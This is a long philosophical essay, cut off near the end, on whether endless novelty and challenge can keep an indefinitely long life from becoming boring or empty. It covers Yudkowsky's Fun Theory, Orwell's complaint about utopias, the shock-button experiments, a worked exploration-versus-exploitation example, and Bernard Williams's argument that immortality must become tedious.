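# Fun Theory and Boredom: Can the Pursuit of Novelty and Challenge Be Endless Without Becoming Empty?

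## The question and where it comes from

Fun Theory is an account of what would make a life worth living once danger, want and forced labour are gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his work on the risks of artificial intelligence, set it out in a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009. He was answering an old worry that a person who lived indefinitely in comfort might run out of things worth doing and end up with either boredom or meaningless pleasure. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave this worry its best-known modern form in 1973, when he argued that an endless life must become tedious.

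Yudkowsky's main example of how such a life could go wrong comes from *Permutation City* (1994), a science-fiction novel by Greg Egan. Peer, a human mind running as software in a simulated world, has rewritten himself to love carving table legs. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes a passage in which he has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. At one leg an hour, without sleep, the legs he has already made would take eighteen and a half years. Earlier, he spent sixty-seven years on the biochemistry of the brain, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, then read all the higher mathematics in the central library and proved new results in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. His "exoself", a program that runs outside his mind and adjusts it, imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals,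 and he has found every one engrossing.

Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying, even though Peer never feels boredom, the unpleasant state of wanting to be engaged and failing to be. Anyone who thinks boredom is the only thing to fear from a long life ought to envy Peer.

Yudkowsky objects that Peer is absorbed in something worthless. He writes that a mind that can do group theory but lives this way might as well rewire itself to enjoy tic-tac-toe, or lie on a pillow as a limbless blob having orgasms. Scott Alexander (2024) makes the same distinction in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, which discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on life after all practical problems have gone. Technology that could edit feelings could give people as much sense of meaning as they wanted, but those feelings might be mistaken. An "empty" life can therefore mean one that is tedious to live or one that is absorbing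 but not worth living. Peer got rid of tedium in a way that left him open to the second objection. One reader rejected that objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, saying that the blob didn't horrify them but an eternity spent proving useless theorems did.

Peer's carving also raises a question about identity. He once cared about mathematics, opera and even the Elysians, the inhabitants of the simulated city, but now he prefers to think about table legs. If a woman hopes to live for a thousand years, and the result is a contented being with her memories but none of her concerns, she may well feel that she did not get what she hoped for. Change alone can't be the problem, because everyone who learns anything changes. Yudkowsky points out that it is easier to invent group theory after solving a Rubik's Cube. A person who went from the cube to group theory would gain new interests by steps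 she could explain, whereas Peer's interests change because a timer ran out. He may also hardly change within each vocation, and Yudkowsky says of the carving that a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time.

Yudkowsky reads Peer's table legs as a picture of a mind that has used up everything better. Another reader objected that the exoself picks tasks at random, so the legs followed the operas by chance. The passage seems to support this objection, since Peer expects to abandon the workshop and the next change is already overdue. His case is a warning about minds that can set their own tastes, not evidence that worthwhile activities run out. That is a separate argument about what Yudkowsky calls Fun Space, all the activities that a given mind could find engaging and learn from.

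### Wanting something for its own sake

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between terminal and instrumental value. Suppose a woman drives across town every Saturday to swim in a lake. If the lake were at the bottom of her garden, she would still swim but wouldn't miss the drive. The drive has instrumental value for her because she wants it for what it brings about, whereas the swim has terminal value because she wants it for its own sake. The swim may also have instrumental value if it keeps her fit. A rough test is to imagine having the result without the activity and ask whether anything is missing.

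Carving table legs normally has instrumental value. Yudkowsky said that he might carve a single leg if it taught him something, and one of his readers thought this too severe and asked why he wouldn't carve four and make a table. Nobody is waiting for Peer's tables, so if his carving has any value, it must be terminal. Another reader noted that people study the brain to cure its disorders, and asked what use it would be to solve an abstruse problem about computing machines. That is a fair question in a world that still has diseases. But people want to be cured so that they can do other things, and the chain of uses has to end in things they want for their own sake. A world without disease or scarcity would remove many instrumental reasons for acting. What people did there would have to be worth doing mostly for itself, and a theory of such a world has to explain what that could be.

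### What "endless" means

People who argue about endless life often mean different things by it. Some mean a very long life, perhaps ten thousand years, that still ends. Others mean a life with no fixed end, though the person can still die in an accident or choose to stop living. Still others mean a life that cannot end, whatever anyone does.

Arguments about one of these often fail for another. One argument is that the world holds only a limited number of worthwhile things. If there are a million and a person gets through one a day, they last about 2,700 years. Somebody who lives for a thousand years would not run out, so the argument does not apply to her. Somebody who cannot die would eventually run out and have infinite time left over, even if there were a billion. Somebody whose life merely has no fixed end could choose to die when she ran out, and she would have had no reason to die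 at eighty.

These open-ended lives would also be shorter than the word "immortal" suggests. A person who never aged, but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in an accident each year, would live for a thousand years on average. Her chance of reaching ten thousand would be about one in 22,000.

The confusion also runs the other way. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* doubted that a human being could have much fun knowing that even suicide was impossible. That may be a good objection to a life that cannot end, but not to one that a person can leave. Yudkowsky himself has not always kept the cases apart. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, an early version of the theory, he describes the fear of running out of fun over "ten thousand or a million years", and then sets out to show that infinite fun is possible, given infinite time (Yudkowsky, 2002). The claim about infinite time is far harder to establish,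 and if it failed, a life of a million years might still be perfectly good.

### Heavens that nobody wants

The worry is much older than any prospect of living longer. In the third book of *On the Nature of Things*, written in the first century BC, the Roman poet Lucretius imagines Nature scolding a man who does not want to die. She says she can devise nothing further to please him, because everything is always the same and would be even if he outlived every generation or never died at all. Lucretius meant this as consolation. In the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Arthur Schopenhauer argued that the trouble lies in wanting itself. To want something is to lack it and so to suffer, but getting it brings boredom, so life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. He remarked that people, having put all the torments in hell, had only boredom left for heaven.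 A supply of new pleasures would answer Lucretius, whose complaint is that the stock of pleasures is fixed, but it would not answer Schopenhauer, who thought each satisfaction ends the want that made it worth having.

George Orwell made a similar complaint about books in an essay published in the socialist weekly *Tribune* just before Christmas, under the name of John Freeman (1943). The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* lists it as "Can Socialists be Happy?"; Yudkowsky cites it as "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Orwell wrote that every attempt to describe permanent happiness has failed. He argued that people want to abolish war, poverty, dirt and overwork, but hardly anyone wants to live in the world without them that H. G. Wells imagined. The Houyhnhnms, the wise horses of Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, lead uneventful, reasonable lives and seem rather glad to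 die. Voltaire gives a king and his mistress an unending round of feasting, hunting and love-making, and Orwell asks who would not sicken of it in a few weeks. He thought the Christian heaven, as writers usually portray it, would attract nobody.

Dickens was the exception, because the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy. Orwell thought this was because they have enough to eat for once and Christmas comes only once a year. He concluded that people can describe happiness only as relief from effort or pain. He compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache". If the relief were permanent, the contrast that produced the happiness would disappear.

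Orwell's evidence is literary, and stories need trouble in a way that lives may not. A dull book about contented people is weak evidence that they would find their own lives dull. Orwell first wrote that human beings seem unable to describe happiness without contrast, "nor perhaps" to imagine it, but a little later he treated the inability to imagine it as a fact. Both claims are about what people can picture. He did not go as far as claiming that happiness itself requires contrast, which would make lasting happiness impossible for anyone. He suggested that the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood and that happiness might always be a by-product, and he advised against detailed prophecy. Yudkowsky agreed with Orwell's complaint about utopias but did not follow this advice.

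Yudkowsky's own diagnosis starts with a mistake about time. According to LessWrong's summary of *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun*, the post that opened the series, people imagining a perfect future tend to picture the moment of hearing the good news ("You don't have to work anymore!") when they ought to picture an ordinary moment ten years later. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) gives the example of a poor and exhausted peasant who hears that in heaven the streets are gold and nobody works. The news is wonderful, but living there might not be much fun two months later. Orwell's man with toothache makes the same error, but described this way it is an error of judgement that a person can correct, for example by asking what the peasant would do on an ordinary day after he had rested.

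People also fill their utopias with things they think they should enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is hymn-singing. A reader who had spent two years at a Bible college pointed out that the last two chapters of Revelation, which describe the heavenly city, do not mention it, and that the hymns come earlier, during the apocalypse. The correction is fair to the Bible, but it does not change the popular picture of heaven that Orwell described.

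Another mistake, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), is to depict the future as comforting and safe. He thinks a good future would make present-day people uncomfortable because it was better. Benjamin Franklin, brought forward to the present, would be delighted by some things and horrified by others, and Yudkowsky attributes the horror to the world having improved. One of his readers asked how he could know that, since Franklin might be horrified by things that really are horrifying. Readers' discomfort with an imagined utopia is therefore poor evidence of whether it would be good or bad.

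### What Yudkowsky set out to show

Yudkowsky already used Peer as an example in the early version of January 2002, where he asked whether a person would have to remove the part of the mind that tires of repetition, as Peer in effect had, to bear eternal life. He answered that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough if it didn't depend on altering the mind this way, and he proposed emotional involvement in an ever-growing range of new and complex problems. He called the discussion "rather shaky" in one respect, because it assumed that some part of the human mind would stay the same indefinitely.

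The later series replaced that page. LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts the posts, lists twenty-six of them in its index, *The Fun Theory Sequence*. Yudkowsky had a practical motive. In a passage that LessWrong's *Fun Theory* reproduces, he explains that critics used the prospect of endless boredom as a decisive argument against extending human life and against cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. If nobody could imagine a future worth living in, few people would work towards one.

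Yudkowsky was also arguing against religious believers who defend God's permission of evil by saying that a hard world teaches responsibility and self-reliance. He replies that one can describe a world that would be better even by those standards, so a benevolent designer would have made that world. Both aims rest on the view that a good life has many ingredients and that maximising any one of them would ruin it. Maximising pleasure alone leads to wireheading, in which an agent produces the reward signal directly, without the thing the signal normally indicates.

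Three of his claims bear most directly on boredom. The first, on learnable novelty, is that people need a supply of new things they can still learn from, large enough to keep up with how fast they generalise. The second, on high challenge, is that a better world should clear away drudgery to make room for more demanding and rewarding work, not abolish effort. The third, on continuous improvement, is that each person's life should keep getting better.

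Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) defines novelty fairly strictly. To a first approximation, something is new if it has a learnable element that earlier insights do not cover. Peer's latest table leg fails that test, and so would most of Lucretius's repeated pleasures. Schopenhauer is harder to answer this way. Against him, Yudkowsky needs a strong form of the claim about challenge, that the effort of pursuing a thing is good in itself, apart from the relief of getting it. Yudkowsky also addresses the danger that people might improve themselves so much that they are no longer the same people. He says they should grow more intelligent fast enough to make sense of their old experiences together, but no faster than they can absorb the new intelligence. *31 Laws of Fun* has many more conditions, about friends, bodies, freedom and rivals, and Yudkowsky leaves the problem of satisfying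 them all at once "as an exercise to the reader".

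## What boredom does, and whether every rational agent would have it

Peer's exoself gives him a new passion every time it changes his vocation, so he never has to look for one. Most people do have to look, and boredom is part of what makes them. A bored man in a waiting room still wants something to occupy his mind, whereas if he were depressed he might have stopped caring about everything. Boredom is unpleasant because he can't find what he wants.

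Psychologists often explain boredom as a signal that a person could put attention or effort to better use elsewhere. Time spent on one activity is lost to others, and someone who never got bored might spend the whole day on a trivial task such as sorting buttons. On this account boredom works rather like hunger, which sends people to look for food well before they starve. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people have many goals at once, and that boredom sets in when the present activity has not lately served the others. That would explain why people can get bored even with work that is going well. The same reader thought boredom might fade with age because older people have fewer goals and mostly know how to reach them.

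If boredom is a signal, it may threaten a very long life less than it seems to. Post45's *Bored As Hell* summarises the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou as holding that moments of boredom pass quickly and show that the bored person still wants to engage with the world. That desire gives the person a reason to look for something better, so it is hard to see how they could be bored indefinitely. The essay is somewhat sympathetic to this view but adds that boredom does little to help the person choose what to do instead. Some people feel bored often and intensely, so wanting to engage with something is not always enough to end the boredom.

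### Alone with a shock button

The best-known experiments on having nothing to do are the eleven studies that Wilson et al. (2014) reported in *Science*. In the basic version, students put away their belongings, including phones and pens, and sat alone in a bare room for six to fifteen minutes. They had to stay awake, remain seated and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, 146 people given these instructions rated their enjoyment 5.12 on average on a nine-point scale. Students who tried it at home enjoyed it less, and about a third of them admitted to cheating, for example by looking at their phones. In another comparison, fifteen people left with only their thoughts rated their enjoyment 3.20 on average, while fifteen who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated theirs 6.87.

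The tenth study added the electric shock. Participants first tried the shock along with some more pleasant stimuli, and said how much of an imaginary five dollars they would pay to avoid it in future. Then they spent fifteen minutes alone with their thoughts and a button that would repeat the shock. Of the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid it, 18 pressed the button at least once: 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women. One man shocked himself 190 times. Wilson et al. concluded that being alone with their thoughts was so unpleasant that it drove many people to shock themselves.

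The figures don't adequately support this conclusion. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the original data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and found that the middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable". Most of the 42 participants never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. The shock was mild, with an average rating of 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral. When the researchers asked the 18 people who pressed it why they had done so, 14 mentioned some kind of curiosity and only four mentioned boredom. Fox and colleagues also pointed out that people would soon tire of eating chocolate for twelve minutes without a break, but nobody would conclude that chocolate was unpleasant.

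Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that all the participants already knew what the shock felt like, and asked why anyone who was enjoying their thoughts would want to check that it still hurt. They also distrusted participants' explanations for shocking themselves, since people often invent reasons for their behaviour afterwards. Fox and colleagues had pointed out that people who shocked themselves enjoyed the session as much as those who didn't. But the ratings covered the whole session, including the shocks, so if the shocks relieved boredom, they could have raised the ratings of the people who chose them. The study can't settle whether people shocked themselves because they were bored, since nobody in it had both the shock button and something interesting to do.

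*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 254 people, which tested whether people who shock themselves while thinking are trying to escape their thoughts. The researchers first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first experiment, 70 people had four buttons, which gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves, and most people tried all four kinds, although anyone who only wanted a distraction could have used the weak shock. Elsewhere in the series, people who had help in thinking pleasant thoughts shocked themselves as much as people with unpleasant ones. Eder and colleagues concluded that many participants were curious about what the shocks would feel like.

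Curiosity and boredom are hard to separate here. People who found the first experiment more boring also pressed the buttons more often, with a correlation of about 0.3, but a row of buttons that do different things would make most people curious. The behaviour fits the idea that boredom is a signal, since people with nothing to do began trying whatever the room offered. It is poor evidence that boredom is worse than pain, and we can learn very little from fifteen minutes in a bare room about how people would experience a thousand years in an interesting world.

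### Which repetitions matter

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* is about how boredom ought to work in the long run. He expects the actual feeling to depend on crude cues, such as how predictable something seems and how much effort it takes. He wants to describe boredom as a value, a standing preference against repetition, held for its own sake whether or not anyone feels bored. The feeling does not always match the value. A student may be bored by a proof that would teach her a great deal, and Peer feels nothing wrong as he starts on his next table leg. Yudkowsky ranks this value with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three human qualities most important to keep if the future is to be good.

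A preference against repetition can't apply to every repetition, because nobody wants to get bored with breathing. Yudkowsky makes exceptions at the bottom and the top. Processes at the bottom, such as breathing and cell division, have so few possible variations that they must repeat, and they support everything else a person does. Activities at the top, such as thinking or changing one's mind in response to evidence, stay the same in outline but leave room for an immense number of different thoughts, and they are part of who a person is. He illustrates boredom applied at the wrong level with a physicist who makes one discovery after another, gets bored with letting observations change her beliefs, and decides to believe whatever she reads on the message board 4chan.

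People should look for novelty in between, in games, books, problems and conversations. Playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever ought to bore us, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. A level that required a new trick would count as new.

Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining a conscious chess program. It plays different opponents, reaches different positions and feels that it never does the same thing twice. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees the same routines evaluate positions and sort possible moves over and over. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that if he ever fully understood intelligence, every new problem would look to him like one more case of being intelligent.

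But the chess games are as varied as they were the day before. The program has only learned a description under which they are all alike. Almost anything is repetitive under a broad enough description; every novel, for example, is a string of letters. Yudkowsky points out that he already knows in outline how learning from evidence works and has not tired of learning. One of his readers made the related point that you can know how to search without knowing what you will find. Another doubted that a musician who could analyze a Bach partita completely would lose interest in it.

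Yudkowsky also suggests that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom, or stop noticing them. This is uncomfortably close to what Peer did. The difference must be that the chess program would stay interested in new positions, whereas Peer can do without novelty. That seems right for these two cases, but it depends on a judgement about which level of description matters, and Yudkowsky gives examples of the levels but no rule for finding them.

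Readers also disagreed about how widely people share this value. One asked whether Yudkowsky was describing human boredom or just his own, since plenty of people are happy to win the same way year after year, and want a new car every year for the status. Somebody replied that such people don't eat the same meal every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema, so their lives are less repetitive than they look. Others argued over people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times. A defender of Yudkowsky said that races against friends are always different, and that he noticed something new every time he watched *King Kong*. But as another reader complained, the word "novelty" loses most of its use if it covers watching the same film again. A safer claim is that people value novelty to different degrees, and that some are content with much less of it than Yudkowsky wants.

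### Trying new things and repeating the best one

Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave people boredom because it was useful, and that they now value novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception. Any intelligent agent might seem to need something like boredom, because an agent that never tried anything new would miss better options. Computer scientists call the choice between trying options whose worth is unknown and repeating the best known option the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Yudkowsky accepts that every agent faces this trade-off, but he denies that handling it well requires anything like human boredom.

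Suppose an agent chooses between two levers each round. The agent knows that the old lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. It has never tried the new lever, which has a 0.3 chance of giving 1 every round and a 0.7 chance of always giving nothing. One pull will show which. If there were only one round, the new lever would be the worse choice, because its average reward is 0.3. But the agent can use what it learns from trying the new lever in every later round.

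With *n* rounds left, there is a 0.3 chance that the new lever is good and yields *n* in total. There is a 0.7 chance that it is bad, in which case the agent gets nothing in the first round and 0.6 in each of the others. The expected total from trying it is therefore 0.3*n* + 0.7 × 0.6(*n* − 1) = 0.72*n* − 0.42, compared with 0.6*n* from staying with the old lever.

| Rounds left | Try the new lever once | Stay with the old lever |
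|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.46 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 6.78 | 6.00 |
| 100 | 71.58 | 60.00 |

Trying the new lever is worthwhile only if at least four rounds remain. Yudkowsky wonders whether this is why people seem to tolerate repetition better as they grow old, since they have less time left to benefit from a discovery. After trying the new lever once, the agent knows everything about both levers, so it pulls the better one in every remaining round. Having a million rounds instead of a hundred would make that one experiment more worthwhile, but the agent would still explore only once.

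Adding more levers would change little. With an endless row of untried levers with the same odds, the agent would need about 3.3 attempts on average to find one that yielded 1. It would then stop trying new ones, because it would know that no lever could do better.

Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it would do a lot of research, because a better method would improve everything it did afterwards. As the discoveries got smaller, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips, always by the best method it knew. It would have explored as much as its goal required and would see nothing wrong with the repetition.

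*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the same argument with an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. The agent can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one over a million years and never eat the same cheesecake twice. Once it expected almost no further improvement, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

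The supplement also considers the best argument for curiosity as a feeling: nobody can calculate in advance which odd facts will matter. A man who digs up a strange patch of soil for no reason may find treasure. But an agent could notice that pointless-looking enquiries sometimes pay off, and then investigate strange patches of soil whenever doing so took little effort, without needing to enjoy it. Such an agent would have no more reason to give itself a love of discovery than we have to take a drug that makes us enjoy opening car doors.

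### Tim Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler, a regular critic of Yudkowsky on LessWrong, argued that boredom would appear in almost any agent with goals, because getting stuck is one of the most common ways to fail. An agent that has to do science and build spaceships can't do the same thing all the time. In his example, a gold-mining machine would never tire of digging holes but would get bored with unprofitable research. He thought boredom was an agent's signal that it had exhausted the opportunities nearby.

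Yudkowsky answered that the mathematics of exploration does not produce anything like human boredom. Tyler replied that the paperclip maximizer stops exploring only because Yudkowsky has given it a problem with nothing left to explore. Real problems may be much larger. Learning how to spread through a galaxy, for example, would take a very long time because the experiments would be so big.

This is a fair criticism of the lever example, which has only two levers and never changes them. Suppose instead that the new lever's payoff changes every fifty rounds, with the same odds as before, and that the agent knows when. It should now test the lever at the start of each period, which raises its expected total for those fifty rounds from 30 to 35.58. It never stops exploring, but it explores in only one round out of fifty and spends the other forty-nine repeating whichever lever is better. If the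 payoff changed more often, the agent should test more often, but with these odds a test is no longer worth making once the payoff changes every three rounds or fewer.

Very large problems support Tyler's argument more. If there is always a better method to find, and finding it is worth the effort, a rational agent will keep looking. Another of Yudkowsky's critics argued that even a paperclip maximizer is in this situation, since some mathematical problems have no general method for solving them and a few might matter for making paperclips. The same critic noted that fruit flies and coastguards both search by mixing many short moves with a few long ones, and took this as evidence that boredom approximates the best way to search.

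Another commenter replied with examples from games. Beginners have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but the variety tends to shrink again as play approaches perfection. Computers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and many of the perfect moves follow no plan a human can recognise. Players have finished *Elden Ring*, a video game designed to challenge experts for many hours, in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. Working out such a method may be fascinating, but it only has to be done once. These games all have fixed rules, and nobody knows whether making paperclips is similar enough for the same pattern to hold.

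Even if Tyler is right that the search goes on forever, it might not produce the variety that people want. His mining machine would look for new ways to find gold, but it would have no reason to write a symphony. It would also experiment only as a means to find gold, so if somebody gave it a complete and reliable list of the best methods, it would use the list and be better off for not having to experiment. Most people would be glad to be given a cure for cancer in the same way, but people who love crosswords want to solve the puzzles themselves.

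In the lever examples, a payoff is worth the same however often the agent has already had it, so the only reason to try something else is to learn. Suppose instead that an agent knows everything about two activities, and that each is worth 1 if the agent did the other one last time but 0.5 if it did the same one. The agent will alternate between them forever, though it has nothing left to learn. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested thinking about food this way, by valuing a whole week of strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday instead of strawberries as such. An agent with such preferences values variety for its own sake, and it is no less rational than one that repeats itself.

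Someone who only disliked doing the same thing twice in a row could alternate between two activities for ever, which would still be dull, so Yudkowsky also wants each new activity to teach something. He thinks aliens might get bored more or less easily than we do. Some might be content as long as the pixels on a screen changed colour. Others might look at one day of one human life and not bother with the rest, and they would never play any game long enough to get good at it. Being rational doesn't determine which of these standards of boredom is correct.

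### One perfect experience, repeated

Later in January 2009, Yudkowsky used boredom as an example in *Value is Fragile*, which argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals come in detail from human values. He asks readers to imagine a mind that has all of those values except boredom. It finds a single, highly refined experience and replays it until the end of time. He thinks the result would be close to worthless, even if that experience contained everything else people care about.

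He also describes a mind that cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings refer to. It feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. It could constantly feel a sense of novelty while nothing new happened to it. So neither a sense of novelty nor Peer's absorption is enough to satisfy boredom as a value.

One commenter disagreed with Yudkowsky about the repeated experience. He said that if an AI took away his boredom and replayed the best moment of his life for millions of years, he would call that a good outcome. Something better might have been possible, but he thought that was true of almost any future. This disagreement is about what is valuable, so no argument about exploration can settle it. Yudkowsky therefore can't assume his readers will agree that such a future is worth almost nothing.

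Another commenter asked whether there is a best moment to repeat, and why it should be the most exciting one rather than the happiest or the most heroic. This reveals a gap in the example, because a mind would choose to repeat one experience only if it judged each moment separately and added up the results. Many human values don't work like that. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up can't do so in a single afternoon, however good it is, and replaying that afternoon would keep him from seeing the rest. A mind that lost boredom but kept values like his would still have some reasons to move on. It might well end up repeating whole lifetimes, but that is very different from repeating one moment. So the example is better evidence that boredom matters than that losing boredom alone would ruin everything.

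In a November 2025 essay on the ways AI might go badly, John David Pressman, who builds AI agents, argues that Yudkowsky misclassifies boredom by treating it as one more thing people happen to want, like the taste of fat. Pressman thinks it is closer to a part of how an agent works. Systems that produce each word or action from the previous ones tend to fall into loops, because every repetition makes another more likely, so a working agent needs something to break the loop. He suggests that human boredom may be the same sort of mechanism operating over several timescales, or else a drive to explore more when learning slows down.

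Pressman therefore expects that AI systems that succeeded humanity would probably get bored in a way we could value, and puts the chance at 90%, with a question mark. He multiplies this by his estimates for five other qualities, including consciousness and caring about one another, and gets 46%. Because the list leaves things out, he lowers that to about one in three. One of his readers pointed out that multiplying the estimates makes sense only if the qualities are independent, and Pressman says not to take the numbers literally.

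Pressman makes a good case that a useful habit can become a basic value. Evolution did this in humans, and training might do the same in a machine. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* accepts that this could happen with language models, but predicts that a capable AI will replace a crude drive with a calculation if it can. Whether the AI would want to depends on whether it has come to value novelty for its own sake. If it has, it would see the replacement as a loss, much as a person would object to a pill that made her enjoy table legs.

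His account of loops is less convincing. A program that keeps printing the same word has got stuck by accident, and a device that interrupts it after a few repetitions will help. The cheesecake eater, by contrast, has compared the alternatives, found none better and decided to have the same thing again. A device that made it stop would obstruct its plans, and it could get round the device with a trivial change, such as a different colour of icing.

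## Williams's argument that an endless life must become tedious

Bernard Williams thought that no human being could enjoy the same thing for ever, as an agent that wanted only cheesecake could. He took his example from *The Makropulos Case*, a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček made into an opera. Its heroine is a singer whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. Originally named Elina Makropulos, she has since used several other names with the same initials, including Emilia Marty. In Williams's telling, she is 342 years old and has been 42 for three hundred years. Her life has become cold and joyless. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses the dose of elixir she needs to go on living, and dies. A young woman then destroys the formula while some older men protest.

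Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), who reject his argument, note that he got her ages slightly wrong, since in the play she is 337 and looks thirty-odd. They add that Williams was 42 when he gave the lecture behind the essay, and he said that 42 seemed an admirable age at which to spend eternity.

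One invented woman is poor evidence about everybody else, especially when her life is so unusual. She has had to keep changing her name and hiding her age, and she has probably outlived most of the people she loved. Loneliness might explain her coldness just as well as boredom does. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also think that three hundred years is far too short to exhaust what a human life can offer. But Williams claimed that, whatever her temperament, it was "almost" enough that she had a human character, so anyone who lived long enough would end up as she did.

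### Desires that give a reason to go on

A woman in hospital may want painkillers, clean sheets and a decent lunch, and still want to die. Williams called these desires conditional, because she has them only on the assumption that she will be alive this afternoon. If she also wants to finish her book or see her son grow up, she has a reason to stay alive, because death would prevent it. Williams called these desires categorical. He imagined a man who considers suicide and decides against it. Whatever desire made him go on can't have been conditional on his being alive, because it settled whether he would be.

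A person can want the same thing with either kind of desire. One writer lives in order to finish her book, while another works on hers because she will be alive anyway and needs something to do. People usually have many categorical desires, and Williams thought that life would lose its meaning only if they lost all or most of them. He doubted that a bare desire to stay alive could take their place, because someone who has seriously asked whether to go on living needs something else to live for.

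### The argument step by step

Williams did not set out his argument in numbered steps, and philosophers still disagree about what it was. The most careful reconstruction comes from Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016). With Gorman's help, we can state it like this:

1. A person has reason to go on living only while she has categorical desires.
2. While her character stays the same, she can take a real interest in only a finite number of things.
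3. Each of these interests would run out in a finite time.
4. So if her character never changed, she would eventually have no categorical desires, and would be permanently bored with no reason to go on.
5. If her character changed enough to give her new interests for ever, her later life would eventually have no real connection with what she wants now.
6. She has no reason now to want a life that has no such connection.
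7. Over endless time, her character must either stay the same or change that much.
8. So an endless life would either bore her permanently or turn into a life that she has no reason now to want.

Premise 2 is about what a person can come to care about, not how many things there are to do in the world. Anybody is free to take up Japanese, tennis or oil painting tomorrow, but they may not be able to care about it. Gorman thinks that what people can come to care about depends on who they are and what they have already done. They can't become interested just by deciding to be. A passenger cares about finding her seat on the plane only because she wants to get to London. Somebody who took up the oboe only to avoid boredom would likewise care about it only as a means, and it would not give her a reason to live.

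This shows that a person's character limits her interests, but not that it limits them to a finite number. A woman who can enjoy only detective stories is very limited, yet there might be no end of detective stories. Gorman recognises this gap and suggests that Williams took it to be a fact of human psychology that everyone would run out of things to enjoy. Neither offers evidence for this, so Premise 2 is a conjecture that could be true of some people and false of others.

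Premise 3 relies on an account of how interests end. Even a dedicated mathematician has had enough after seven hours, though the mathematics is as interesting as it was that morning. Usually she has tired of one way of attending to it, and a night's sleep restores her interest. Gorman contrasts the mathematician with someone who has seen a favourite film hundreds of times. This viewer still thinks the film is good, but she has noticed, compared and judged everything in it that she can respond to, so rest won't help. Williams had in mind a person who is in this condition about the whole of life, and who correctly feels that nothing could interest her any more.

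This also answers an objection from John Martin Fischer. Williams wrote that an immortal would need something that made boredom "unthinkable", and Fischer asked why immortals should have to meet that standard when mortals have dull afternoons too. On Gorman's reading, an immortal can have any number of dull afternoons, as long as she does not run out of things to live for.

### Pleasures that can be repeated

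Fischer distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. A man who swims across a cold lake to prove he can has a self-exhausting pleasure, because afterwards he has nothing left to prove. Repeatable pleasures, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, are ones people go on enjoying as long as they leave enough time between occasions. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. Fischer thinks that a suitable mixture of repeatable pleasures could give someone a reason to live for ever, so he rejects premise 3, that every interest runs out.

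Lamont's example is weaker than it looks, because his desire for water was conditional on his being alive to feel thirsty. Hardly anyone goes on living in order to drink water. Music is a better example, since a man might well want to live so that he can hear an opera again. Gorman mentions that the philosopher Derek Parfit said he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan and Isolde*.

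Gorman objects that boredom is a response to a lack of interest, not a lack of pleasure, so repeated pleasures would prevent it only if they were varied enough. That seems too strict. Some pleasures return because an appetite returns, and people can look forward to breakfast each morning without finding anything new in it. Fischer admits that a life of good meals, beautiful music and "great sex" once a month would lack much of what people value. He claims only that the person living it would have some reason to prefer it to death. That is plausible, and it is enough to show that premise 3 is not obviously true. But Parfit's evidence covered only decades, so it can't establish whether he would still enjoy *Figaro* after ten thousand years.

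### Books in a library

Another reply concerns desires that are not about one's own experiences, such as the desire to cure diseases, write novels, understand the universe or look after friends. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin accuse Williams and his allies of imagining these projects as the books in a large library, which a reader with unlimited time would finish. But people keep writing books, so by the time an immortal had read every interesting novel on her list, there would be many more. They say that Wowbagger the Infinitely Prolonged, a bored immortal in one of Douglas Adams's novels, makes the same mistake when he decides to insult everyone in the universe in alphabetical order. People whose names begin with A would go on being born after he had reached B.

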